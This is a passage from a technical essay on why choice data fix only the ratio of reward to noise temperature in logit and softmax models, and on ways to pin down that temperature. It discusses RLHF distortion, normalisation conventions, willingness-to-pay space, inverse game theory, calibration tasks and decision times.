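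Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every user has the same β, but different users may want different things. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

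(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible responses, however many users take part. This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

A small example based on their proof shows where the loss comes from. Let β = 5. A fifth of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group picks a 99 per cent of the time and the second picks it 38 per cent of the time, so a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The pooled data suggest indifference, although a has an average utility of 0.20 and each alternative has 0.08. The first group's utility gap is ten times as large as the second's, but its choice probability is only about four times as far from 50 per cent, because the softmax curve flattens as the gap grows. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar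 example in which the responses look equally good although one has the highest expected reward.

Higher values of β make the worst case worse, even though they mean more careful choices, because error-free choices show only which option has higher utility, not by how much. When β is small, choice probabilities are nearly linear in utility gaps, so counting wins approximates adding up utilities, though detecting the differences takes many more comparisons.

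Some methods produce more distortion than necessary. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. This method looks for a model whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any permitted alternative. For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about β, which is roughly twice the lowest possible. When developers limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

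The loss in this analysis has a different cause from the mistake with A and B, because all raters here share one β. If each rater answered the same questions many times, an analyst who knew that β could work out every rater's utility gaps and avoid the loss. With A and B, she already knows both ratios exactly and still selects the wrong option. Collecting more answers from each rater therefore solves only the problem that Gölz and colleagues describe.

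These bounds also describe worst cases, and the losses on real preferences may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure welfare. In the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that can choose different coffees for different groups reduced this to 1.08. However, their theory assumes a common β, and their measure of welfare averages ratings across people, so the experiment does not show how much unequal noise would reduce welfare.

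Real raters probably differ in noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists expertise, attention and consistency among the ways they may vary. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats each annotator's inverse temperature as a measure of commitment, with 0 for someone who labels at random. In a pooled fit, a less committed rater has less influence because her choices are closer to 50–50. That is reasonable if everyone is judging the same fact, such as whether a calculation is correct, since careful raters provide better evidence. But if raters are saying what they want for themselves, the fit gives less weight to people who were tired or rushed, even if they had the most at stake.

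## Fixing the unit of reward and estimating both quantities

Choices leave one number undetermined, so an analyst who fixes one can report all the others. In the earlier toll example, the commuter's log-odds of taking a route fell by 0.2 for each extra minute and by 0.6 for each extra euro. The table gives this result in five units.

| What the analyst fixes | Dislike of a minute | Dislike of a euro | τ |
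|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The weight vector has length 1 | 0.316 | 0.949 | 1.58 |
| The best and worst trips are 1 apart | 0.022 | 0.067 | 0.11 |
| A euro counts as 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A minute counts as 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The third row assumes that trips take 30 to 60 minutes and cost up to €5 in tolls. In every row, dividing the two weights by τ gives 0.2 and 0.6, so all five rows predict the same choices.

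### What speaks for each unit

Setting τ = 1 requires no knowledge of the agent, and most software does it by default. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for one such program, explains that standard logit models have a noise variance of π²/6, or about 1.6, which is the variance of Gumbel noise when τ = 1. A model with a noise variance of 1 would describe the same preferences with weights about 1.3 times smaller, so weights from different models need converting before comparison. The drawback of setting τ = 1 is that the agent's own noise becomes the unit. If the commuter slept badly and her τ doubled, all her fitted weights would halve, although she would still want the same things.

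Fixing the length of the weight vector treats all features alike. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares this method with fixing the weight of one chosen feature at 1 or −1. Fixing one weight excludes anyone who does not care about that feature and exaggerates the differences between people who hardly care about it. Suppose two commuters both give a euro spent a weight of −1, but one gives a minute of travel a weight of −100 and the other −200. Their weights for travel time differ by a factor of two, but the directions of their weight vectors differ by only 0.3 degrees, and they would make nearly the same trade-offs.

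However, the length of a weight vector depends on the units of the features. A commuter with weights of 1 per minute and 3 per euro has a vector of the same length as one with weights of 3 per minute and 1 per euro. If the analyst measures time in hours, the weights become (60, 3) and (180, 1), and the second vector is about three times as long as the first. This is harmless if she only wants to choose a unit for one person's reward, but it makes it strange to assume that two people's rewards have equal length.

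Fixing the range of the reward avoids this problem, because the gap between the best and worst outcomes is then the same whether time is measured in minutes or hours. Theorists often do this. Gölz and colleagues, for example, assumed that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. But the unit then depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the city introduced a €10 toll, the commuter's τ would fall from 0.11 to 0.083 without any change in her behaviour.

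Economists often prefer to use a feature as the unit because it makes the results easier to interpret. Money is the most common choice, but some goods, such as state schools, have no price. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) describes studies that set the weight on distance to −1, so that a family's liking for a school is measured as the distance it would travel to attend. This assumes that distance is unrelated to the family's unrecorded tastes. If families move close to schools they already like, distance will appear to matter more than it does, and the study will understate how far they would travel.

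### When a convention becomes an assumption

If no unit of reward has been chosen yet, saying that the commuter's τ is 1 defines the unit, so the statement cannot be false. Saying that her τ is one minute makes a claim about her, which would be wrong if her τ were actually five minutes.

Gao makes this distinction precise. Parameter values that imply the same distribution of data form a class, and a normalisation picks one member from each class. Here, each class consists of a pair (θ, τ) and all its positive multiples. Gao proves that a normalisation never changes the set of answers that the data allow to a question fixed in advance. If doubling θ and τ changes the answer, the data still allow many answers after the normalisation, even though the software prints only one.

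Fixing the unit does not fix the zero point. Gao compares the problem to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, an increase of 1,000 per cent in Celsius but only 3.6 per cent in kelvin. Likewise, "the new road raises the commuter's reward by 20 per cent" has no meaning until someone defines zero reward.

An analyst can fix only one number without adding an assumption. If she sets τ = 1 for two commuters and then adds their rewards, she assumes that both are equally noisy in some common unit. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) handle a similar situation correctly in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learn a reward from experts in one environment, such as drivers on a test track, and use it to train a policy for another, such as city streets. They set the experts' temperature to 1 and express the new policy's temperature relative to it. An engineer who chooses 0.5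 for the city specifies half the experts' noise, whatever that was in minutes. Setting both temperatures to 1 by default would require the new policy to be as noisy as the experts.

A restriction on scale can also be an assumption rather than a convention if other parts of the model have already fixed the scale. *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) finds this in research on how children acquire skills, where some restrictions that seem harmless change the model's predictions. The same problem can arise with the formula printed by Ghosal and colleagues. Its entropy weight is fixed, so an analyst who also set β = 1 would be making a claim about the person.

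### Money as the unit

The commuter's reward for a route can be written as

−0.6 × (toll + 0.33 × minutes)

The expression in brackets is the full cost of the trip in euros, and 0.33 is the value of a minute to her. Economists call this form willingness-to-pay space. They call the usual form, which has a separate weight for each feature, preference space.

When everyone has the same weights, each set of weights in one form corresponds to exactly one set in the other, provided that the weight on cost is not zero. The two forms therefore have the same best fit and give the same estimated value of a minute, with the same standard error. Many published papers treat them as rival models and report that one fits better. Hess, drawing on earlier proofs, explained in November 2026 why this is a mistake in this case.

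The analyst still has to fix a unit in either form. She can set τ = 1 and estimate the 0.6, as most software does, or set the weight on cost to −1 and estimate the noise, which gives τ = €1.67, or 1/0.6. Hess traces part of the confusion to authors who describe the second procedure while their software uses the first.

The usual form is easier to fit because its log-likelihood is concave with a single peak. In willingness-to-pay space, if an optimiser starts with the wrong sign for the weight on cost, that weight can drift towards zero while the value of a minute grows without limit. The analyst can avoid this by fitting the usual form and dividing the weights afterwards.

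The money value of a change does not depend on the unit of reward. If the commuter's noise stands for private reasons, she loses τ log 1.5 units of reward when Station Street closes. Dividing this by the reward she loses per euro gives €0.68 in every row of the first table. Gao shows that the unit cancels in the same way for any change in the options, as long as the model is logit and each euro lowers reward by the same amount.

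Money is a poor unit if that last condition fails. Suppose cost enters the reward as a logarithm, so an extra euro matters less on an expensive trip. In an example from Hess, a person on a €10 trip values a minute at €0.20. Under this model, she would pay €8.20 to save half an hour, rather than the €6 obtained by multiplying €0.20 by 30.

The analyst must also describe how people differ in their dislike of spending money and time. If she assumes that the two dislikes vary independently, she implies that people who care more about money put a lower euro value on their time. If she instead assumes that dislike of spending money varies independently of the euro value of time, she implies that people who care more about money also dislike spending time more. According to Hess, such differences in assumptions explain the better fits that researchers have credited to one form or the other. The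 differences disappear if, for example, all the weights have lognormal distributions and the analyst lets them correlate freely.

### Normalised least squares

An analyst who assumes a length for θ can estimate θ and τ together. Virk and colleagues' method, normalised least squares, does this in three steps. Suppose the commuter has made 1,000 visits across three cafés. The first feature records whether a café has a garden, and the second whether it has good coffee.

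| Café | Features | Share of visits | Log-odds against the plain café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | 0.108 | 0 |
| Garden | (1, 0) | 0.358 | 1.2 |
| Good coffee | (0, 1) | 0.534 | 1.6 |

The analyst first turns the shares into log-odds. For the café with a garden, log(0.358/0.108) = 1.2.

She then regresses the log-odds on the feature differences, without an intercept. Under the model, each log-odds is the dot product of θ/τ and the feature difference, so the regression coefficients, here (1.2, 1.6), estimate θ/τ.

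Finally, she splits the ratio θ/τ = (1.2, 1.6) into θ and τ. The ratio has length √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. If θ has length C, then C/τ = 2, so τ = C/2. Multiplying the ratio by τ gives θ. With C = 1, τ = 0.5 and θ = (0.6, 0.8). With C = 5, τ = 2.5 and θ = (3, 4). Both answers reproduce the shares exactly, and under both a garden is worth three quarters as much as good coffee.

With three cafés and two features, the regression fits perfectly. A fourth café with both a garden and good coffee should have log-odds of 2.8. If the commuter's visits gave 2.6 instead, no weights would fit all three log-odds, and least squares would give (1.13, 1.53). With C = 1, τ would be 0.52. The method would fail if she never visited one of the cafés, because its log-odds would be minus infinity.

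More data make the estimate of τ more precise, but only for the assumed length C. With C = 1, the 1,000 visits to the three cafés give a 95 per cent interval for τ of about 0.43 to 0.57. With 100,000 visits split among the cafés in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.493 to 0.507. If the true length is 5, the true τ is 2.5, which is far above both intervals.

Noisy agents require much more data. Suppose the commuter had the same θ of (0.6, 0.8) but a τ of 5. She would visit the cafés almost equally often, and the regression coefficients would have a length of only 0.2. After 1,000 visits, the interval for that length would run from about 0.01 to 0.39. Since τ is 1 divided by the length, it could be anything from 2.6 to more than 50.

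### Games in which both players choose noisily

Virk and colleagues developed the method for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a penalty kick, for example, the kicker aims left or right, and the keeper dives to one side. If the keeper picks the correct side, she saves the shot. Otherwise, the kicker always scores on the left, the kicker's stronger side, and scores half the time on the right. Let θ be the value of a goal to the kicker, which equals the keeper's loss.

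In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose by softmax, and each judges her options by how the other actually plays. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) describes the noise as mistakes that the other player correctly anticipates. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) instead treats each player as a population whose members have private leanings towards particular actions. As with a single commuter, both interpretations can give the same choice probabilities.

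If a goal is worth twice τ, the kicker aims left 52.17 per cent of the time and the keeper dives left 63.77 per cent of the time. An analyst can work backwards from these two frequencies:

| | Chance of a goal, left | Chance of a goal, right | Advantage of left | Log-odds of left | Implied θ/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker | 0.362 | 0.319 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 2 |
| Keeper | 0.239 | 0.522 | 0.283 | 0.565 | 2 |

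The kicker's advantage is measured in extra goals and the keeper's in goals prevented. Dividing each player's log-odds by her advantage (before rounding) gives θ/τ = 2 for both players. The record still determines only this ratio, not θ and τ separately. The two ratios agree because the model gives both players the same temperature. If the keeper were twice as noisy as the kicker, the ratio from the keeper's row would be half the kicker's.

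Players who never make mistakes reveal less. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the kicker aims left a third of the time and the keeper dives left two thirds of the time, however much a goal is worth. So the record does not determine even the ratio. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) points out that a game in which nothing has any value is consistent with every Nash equilibrium. Similarly, for games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that an observer can learn the responder's payoffs more efficiently if she responds noisily.

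### When one pair of values fits

Larger games provide more equations. If the players have m and n actions, comparing each action with a reference action gives m + n − 2 log-odds. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, solve these equations by least squares when τ is known. Virk and colleagues treat τ as unknown and write the equations as

Xθ = τy

Each row of X is the difference in features between an action and the reference action, averaged over the opponent's actions and weighted by how often she plays each one. The vector y contains the log-odds. Once the analyst has filled in X and y from the observed frequencies, the system is linear in θ and τ together, so ordinary regression is enough, although Virk and colleagues call the system bilinear.

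They assume that the length of θ is a known constant C, and then set C = 1 "without loss of generality". Once C is known, setting it to 1 only changes the unit, but assuming that C is known is a factual assumption.

Under that assumption, they prove that exactly one pair (θ, τ) fits the true choice probabilities if and only if two conditions hold. The rank condition requires the columns of X to be linearly independent. In the café example, it would fail if every café with a garden also had good coffee, because we could then infer only the combined value of the two from the visits, and many combinations of weights would fit even with a known length. The non-uniformity condition requires that the players do not choose all their actions equally often.

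In a game, the analyst cannot check the rank condition from the rules alone, because X depends on how the opponent plays. If the kicker were equally good on both sides, both players would choose each side half the time, whatever the values of θ and τ. The average advantage of left over right would be 0 for both players, so X and y would contain only zeros.

The non-uniformity condition is redundant when the model is correct and X has full rank. Uniform play would make y zero, and the only solution would then be θ = 0, which contradicts the assumption that θ has positive length.

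Virk and colleagues also prove that the errors in θ and τ shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), where N is the number of observed plays, so four times as much data halves them. The guarantee requires a minimum probability for every action, because the log-odds of very rare actions are unstable. Other things being equal, the bound on the error in τ grows roughly with the square of τ, which matches the trouble with the noisy café visitor.

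### Games with several stages

The method extends to Markov games, in which the players' actions also affect the next state. The analyst estimates how often each player takes each action in each state, stacks the equations from all the states, and runs one regression. This gives τ and the weights of the Q-function. She puts both into the Bellman equation to calculate the reward at each step.

This version assumes that the length of the Q-function's weight vector is known, not the length of the reward's. Q includes everything a player expects to gain later, so its size depends on the discount factor, the transitions and both players' strategies. An analyst could therefore know that each goal is worth 1 and still not know this length. If she assumed twice the true length, her estimates of Q, τ and the reward would all double.

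Here the rank condition also rules out features that depend only on the state. Such a feature has the same value for every action, so it cancels from every log-odds and leaves a column of zeros in X. Excluding these features removes the additive ambiguity by restricting the form of Q, but the data still provide no evidence about the part of Q that depends only on the state.

### What the simulations compare

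Virk and colleagues tested the method on random games with 10 actions per player, five features, a τ of 2 and a θ of length 1. On a logarithmic scale, the errors in θ and τ fell with slopes of −0.49 and −0.48 as the sample grew, close to the predicted −0.5. In Markov games with eight states, the slopes were between −0.52 and −0.54. The recovered reward changed little when the transition probabilities were estimated from the same data rather than taken as known.

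They also compared normalised least squares with the method of Liao and colleagues, which requires a value for τ. Each game had 10,000 observed plays, and the errors below are averages over 50 trials.

| Information given to the method | Average error in θ |
|---|---|
| True length of θ (1) | 0.124 |
| True τ (2) | 0.140 |
| Wrong τ (1) | 0.503 |
| Wrong τ (4) | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues take the comparison as strong support for estimating τ, since their method matches the one given the true τ and clearly beats those given a wrong value. But the two large errors are predictable from the wrong values themselves. Both methods with wrong values use the same regression, which estimates θ/2 because the true τ is 2. Multiplying by an assumed τ of 1 leaves θ/2, which is 0.5 away from θ because θ has length 1. Multiplying by 4 gives 2θ, which is 1.0 away. Sampling error accounts for the small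 remainder, since halving the 0.140 for τ = 1 and doubling it for τ = 4 predicts total errors of about 0.505 and 1.038.

Normalised least squares may have done slightly better than the method that was given τ because forcing the estimate to have the correct length removes any error along the direction of θ. If sampling error is spread evenly over five dimensions, removing one reduces the average error from 0.140 to about 0.125, and the simulation gave 0.124.

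So the winning method had no less information than its rival. It used the true length instead of the true temperature, and with enough data either one determines the other. A balanced comparison would also have tested wrong lengths. Apart from sampling error, assuming a length of 0.5 gives the same θ as assuming a τ of 1, with an error of about 0.5. Assuming a length of 2 gives an error of about 1.0, as does assuming a τ of 4.

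Virk and colleagues tested wrong lengths in a separate experiment, with a true length of 5 and assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times as large. The estimated τ was wrong by the same factor as the assumed length, but the direction of θ stayed accurate. This is expected, because the method uses the assumed length only in the last step, after the regression has fixed the direction. An analyst who needs only the direction can therefore skip that step, but one who needs the size of the reward or the temperature has to justify the assumed length. The researchers set the length themselves in the simulations, but it is hard to see what evidence would establish it for a real commuter, whose weights combine minutes, euros and turns.

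## Measuring the noise level with additional evidence

An analyst who cannot justify a length for θ can try to measure τ instead, which would also give her θ. She could estimate τ from a task whose reward she already knows, from the time the commuter takes to make each decision, or from choices that involve a known sum of money.

### Tasks with a known reward

Suppose the commuter plays a driving game in which every coin is worth one point. Researchers call this kind of game a calibration task. When one path has two more coins than the other, she picks it 73 per cent of the time. Her log-odds of picking it are 1, so her τ is 2 points. On real roads, when one route is five minutes faster than the other, she also picks it 73 per cent of the time. If her τ is 2 points there too, five minutes are worth 2 points to her.

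This assumes that she tries to collect coins and is equally noisy when she pursues her own aims. The second assumption is hard even to state precisely, because a point may be worth nothing to her outside the game.

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on simulated people who moved across a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. Each reward gave every colour a value. They set four random rewards, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that made those responses most probable. They then collected five responses to a reward the algorithm did not know, and inferred that reward using the fitted β. They did this separately for demonstrations of a route, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops, in which the person decides when to halt a moving robot.

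The main measure was regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that a robot loses by optimising the inferred reward. For very noisy people, using the fitted β led to much lower regret than using a default of 1, and to about the same regret as using the true β. The average error in the fitted β was only about 0.05. For people less noisy than a β of 1 implies, using the default hardly increased regret, but it made the inferred weights less accurate.

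### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose a commuter cares only about minutes, but an analyst thinks it equally likely that she cares only about tolls, and assumes a weight of size 1 in either case. The analyst watches her make ten choices between routes that differ by one minute and have the same toll. The commuter's true β is 1, and she takes the faster route seven times. If she cared only about tolls, she would choose between these routes at random.

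| Assumed β | Probability that she cares about minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 59% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 1.8 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

With β = 5, the model predicts that someone who cares about travel time will take the slower route about once in 150 choices. An analyst who sees three slow choices out of ten will therefore be almost certain that the person doesn't care about travel time. With β = 0.2, the analyst learns less than she could from the same choices, but she still favors the correct conclusion.

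Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this asymmetry. One is that the analyst becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0, every reward explains every choice equally well, so she learns nothing. As β goes to infinity, only rewards that rank the chosen option first keep any probability. The proof compares these two extremes for a single choice. Over several choices, confidence need not rise steadily. In the table, it grows, disappears at β = 1.8, and then returns in favour of the wrong reward.

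Another proposition is that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proof shows only that this likelihood is at most exp(−β × the reward given up). With three or more options, the likelihood can rise at first, because a higher β also makes options worse than the chosen one less probable. As β grows large, the likelihood must approach zero because its upper limit does.

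The remaining proposition, about people who never err, is meant to show that a low β is also safe for careful people, but it does not hold in general, for the reasons given earlier.

A wrong β does this damage only because the candidate rewards have a fixed size. If the analyst had also considered a weight of 0.2 on minutes, assuming β = 5 would have changed only the size of the inferred reward. In the gridworlds, the true reward and all 1,000 candidates had length 1, so the algorithm could not offset a wrong β by rescaling the reward. A real person's reward has no known length, so an analyst who takes β from a calibration task should normally leave the length of θ free.

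### Biased choices and real users

People also make systematic errors, which softmax noise does not describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who chose by softmax with β = 1 over distorted values. The myopic ones gave too little weight to later rewards. Those with an extremal bias paid too much attention to the most intense moment of a route. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it.

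Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret for the myopic and extremal biases, but not for optimism. When people had both the myopic and extremal biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β helped little when myopic people gave emergency stops.

Part of the explanation is how well β carried over between rewards. For myopic people, the fitted β was nearly the same whichever reward they pursued, so calibrating on one reward was informative about the next. For optimists, it varied much more. But with extreme myopia, the method did worse than one with a correct model of the bias, even though β carried over well and softmax fitted the behaviour closely. Many different rewards explained such short-sighted behaviour about equally well.

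The researchers also ran a study with seven users aged 21 to 58. Each user gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They made the demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls. For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the responses for the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request, because β also affects which question the algorithm judges most informative.

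The experimenters set all five rewards, including the one the algorithm had to infer. The study is therefore evidence that β carries over from one assigned reward to another, but it did not test whether β also carries over to people's own goals. Ghosal and colleagues describe how to obtain β in practice as an open question.

Even on assigned tasks, β depends on the conditions. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016), 30 people solved puzzles under different time limits. The fitted β rose roughly logarithmically with the time allowed. An analyst who calibrates on unhurried choices and then studies hurried ones will overestimate β, which is more harmful than underestimating it.

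The way a task pays also matters. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) distinguishes choices in which people receive the option they pick from tasks that pay a fixed sum for a correct answer. Suppose the commuter earns €1 for correctly saying which of two pictures has more dots, whether the difference is two dots or fifty. If the analyst fits a softmax to the difference in dots, the resulting temperature is in dots, and the analyst cannot use it for choices about minutes or euros.

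### Decision times in the drift-diffusion model

Decision times might reveal the noise level without an assigned reward. Psychologists often explain them with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. The evidence starts at 0 and moves at an average rate v, called the drift, which represents the value gap. Random noise with a variance of 1 per second pushes it up and down. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches a, and the second if it reaches −a. Then

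P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where P is the probability of choosing the first option and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first formula is the softmax rule with a value gap of v and τ = 1/(2a). A cautious person, who waits for more evidence, therefore has a low temperature.

Suppose two people each pick the better option 73.1 per cent of the time. Then 2av = 1 for both, which is all we can learn from their choices. But one takes 1.85 seconds on average and the other takes 0.46. Since av = 0.5, the second formula gives v² = 0.5 × tanh(0.5) / (mean time), or 0.231 divided by the mean time.

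| Mean decision time | Drift v | Boundary a | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 s | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.46 s | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The faster person has twice the value gap and twice the temperature.

However, the table measures everything in units of diffusion noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ per square root of a second instead of 1, the formulas become

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

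mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/σ²)

Doubling the drift v, the boundary a and the noise σ together changes neither the choice probabilities nor the distribution of decision times. The faster person might have the same drift of 0.35 as the slower one, with a σ of 0.5 and a boundary of 0.35. On this reading, she gets clearer evidence but doesn't care more about the choice. Decision times therefore separate reward from caution, but not from the noise in the evidence. For one person, σ = 1 is only a choice of unit, but to compare two people or two tasks, the analyst has to assume that σ is the same in both.

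### Decision times in preference learning

Decision times are useful mainly because they remain informative when choices do not. With a = 1, a person with a drift of 3 picks the better option 99.8 per cent of the time, and a person with a drift of 6 almost always does. We can't tell them apart from a short record of choices, but the first takes 0.33 seconds on average to decide and the second 0.17.

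*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses decision times to find a person's favourite option with fewer questions. The method codes the two choices as 1 and −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time. Under the model, the result is v/a, where v is the value gap between the options and a is the person's caution, so a linear regression on the options' features estimates θ/a. Choices alone estimate 2aθ. If a person became twice as cautious, her rewards would appear to double in a choice-only fit and to halve in the fit that also uses decision times. Multiplying the two estimates of a value gap gives 2v², which removes a. The paper's method doesn't need this step because it needs only the ranking of options, which a does not affect.

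Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three real datasets and simulated further answers from the fitted models. In all three, the method with decision times picked the wrong option less often than the choice-only method. It did about as well with total response times, which include the time needed to take in the question. Because the simulated answers followed the model, these results do not test whether real people follow it. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable when crowdsourced workers are not paying attention.

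*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the approach to neural reward models. For linear rewards, it shows that the error of choice-only learning can grow exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error of its own method grows only polynomially. The paper sets the boundary a to 1 and explains that if a is unknown, the method learns the reward divided by a. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the boundaries to ±½. Either convention works for one person, but applying it to data from several people assumes that they are all equally cautious.

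There is also evidence from real decisions. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. They fitted a model to 100 choices from each person and predicted 40 more, with an average error rate of 6 per cent. Adding response times improved the predictions and raised the estimates of people's patience. These results support the model as a description of such choices, but they don't establish that everyone has the same σ.

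Decision times may also make it easier to solve Gölz and colleagues' problem with pooled preferences, in which each person answers only once. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, let each person have her own drift but assume that everyone shares one unknown boundary. They estimate the boundary from the fastest decisions, which occur when noise carries the evidence to a boundary almost at once. The frequency of these decisions depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. They then weight each choice by a function of its decision time, so that the weighted average converges to the average drift in the population. On simulated data and on the same experiment about payments, this did as well as a method that was given the boundary, while the estimate from choices alone had a bias that more data did not remove.

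The method relies on very fast decisions, so it is sensitive to reading time. If everyone spends a second reading before starting to decide, there are no very fast responses, and the boundary looks much further away than it is. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for this. They also note that a shared boundary amounts to a shared temperature. The method therefore helps with people who want different things but are equally noisy. It does not cover A and B from the earlier example, whose temperatures were 4 and 1. So far, standard datasets for training language models do not record response times.

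### What times reveal without a full model

An analyst may not want to rely on the exact formulas of the drift-diffusion model. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, assume only that people decide faster when the value gap is larger. Suppose a commuter picks café X over café Y on 60 per cent of visits. She might still value Y more on average, if her preference for X is slight on most days and her preference for Y is strong on the rest. In that case she would choose Y quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that X has at least as high an average value if, for every time t,

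F(Y,t) ≤ p/(1−p) × F(X,t)

where p is the share of visits on which she picks X, and F(X,t) and F(Y,t) are the shares of X choices and Y choices that she makes within time t. Here p/(1−p) is 1.5. If she makes 20 per cent of her X choices within two seconds, she can make at most 30 per cent of her Y choices that fast.

The analyst can infer more by making stronger assumptions about the noise. If the noise is symmetric, the analyst can sometimes rank two cafés that the commuter never compared directly, by looking at how quickly she chose a third café over each of them. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, as in the softmax model, the analyst can predict how often she would choose each one. But none of these results gives the absolute size of a reward, because scaling the rewards and the noise together changes neither the rankings nor the choice probabilities.

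Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) explain in *Time is Knowledge* that an analyst who knows the exact function that turns value gaps into decision times can recover the whole distribution of value gaps. If she knows only that larger gaps produce faster decisions, she can multiply every gap by a positive constant k and adjust the function to fit the same data, so the data do not determine the scale of the gaps.

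The basic pattern has broad support. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), for example, people took longest where the fitted model predicted indifference. But a quick decision can also mean that the question was easy. Benkert and colleagues cite a classic example in which someone chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. She always takes the dollar, and decides almost immediately, although very little is at stake. Choosing between Paris and Rome may take her much longer and matter more. Asking everyone a baseline question can correct for people who are generally slow, but not for a question that confuses one group more than another.

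### Choices with a known payment

In the earlier example of free routes, the analyst could not tell whether the commuter valued a minute at €1 with τ = €5 or at €2 with τ = €10. She can find out by paying the commuter to take the slower route:

| Payment for the slower route | Share of fast trips if τ = €5 | Share of fast trips if τ = €10 |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 73% | 73% |
| €5 | 50% | 62% |
| €10 | 27% | 50% |

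Each extra euro of payment lowers the log-odds that she takes the faster route by 1/τ, so the analyst can estimate τ from how strongly her choices respond to the payment. If the true τ is €5, then 100 choices with no payment and 100 with a payment of €10 would give a 95 per cent interval of about €3.80 to €7.30.

This gives τ only in euros. It requires that each euro has the same value to her and that the payment does not change how carefully she chooses.

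### Whether the noise stays the same when stakes rise

If τ stayed at €5 whatever the stakes, multiplying every payoff by 10 would multiply the log-odds by 10. A person who picked the better option 73 per cent of the time would then pick it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If τ rose in proportion to the stakes, she would still pick it 73 per cent of the time. An experimenter who raises the stakes by a known factor can therefore measure the factor by which τ changes, but not its original size. For example, if doubling the stakes led her to pick the better option 80 per cent of the time, the log-odds would have risen from 1 to 1.39 rather than to 2, so τ must have grown by 44 per cent.

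Experiments give little support to a constant τ. If τ were constant, making a goal ten times as valuable in the earlier penalty kick game would cut the kicker's share of shots to the left from 52 to 36 per cent. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested this kind of prediction in games with a similar structure and found little evidence for it. The model fitted significantly better when it allowed for differences between players.

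Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised stakes by a factor of 100, to more than a month's income, for 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students worked on problems that often mislead people, such as probability judgments in which people tend to ignore how common something is. With very high stakes they took 40 per cent longer, but their performance improved very little or not at all. This is strong evidence against the idea that enough money eliminates errors, but weaker evidence about τ, because a person who misunderstands a problem will make the same mistake however carefully she works.

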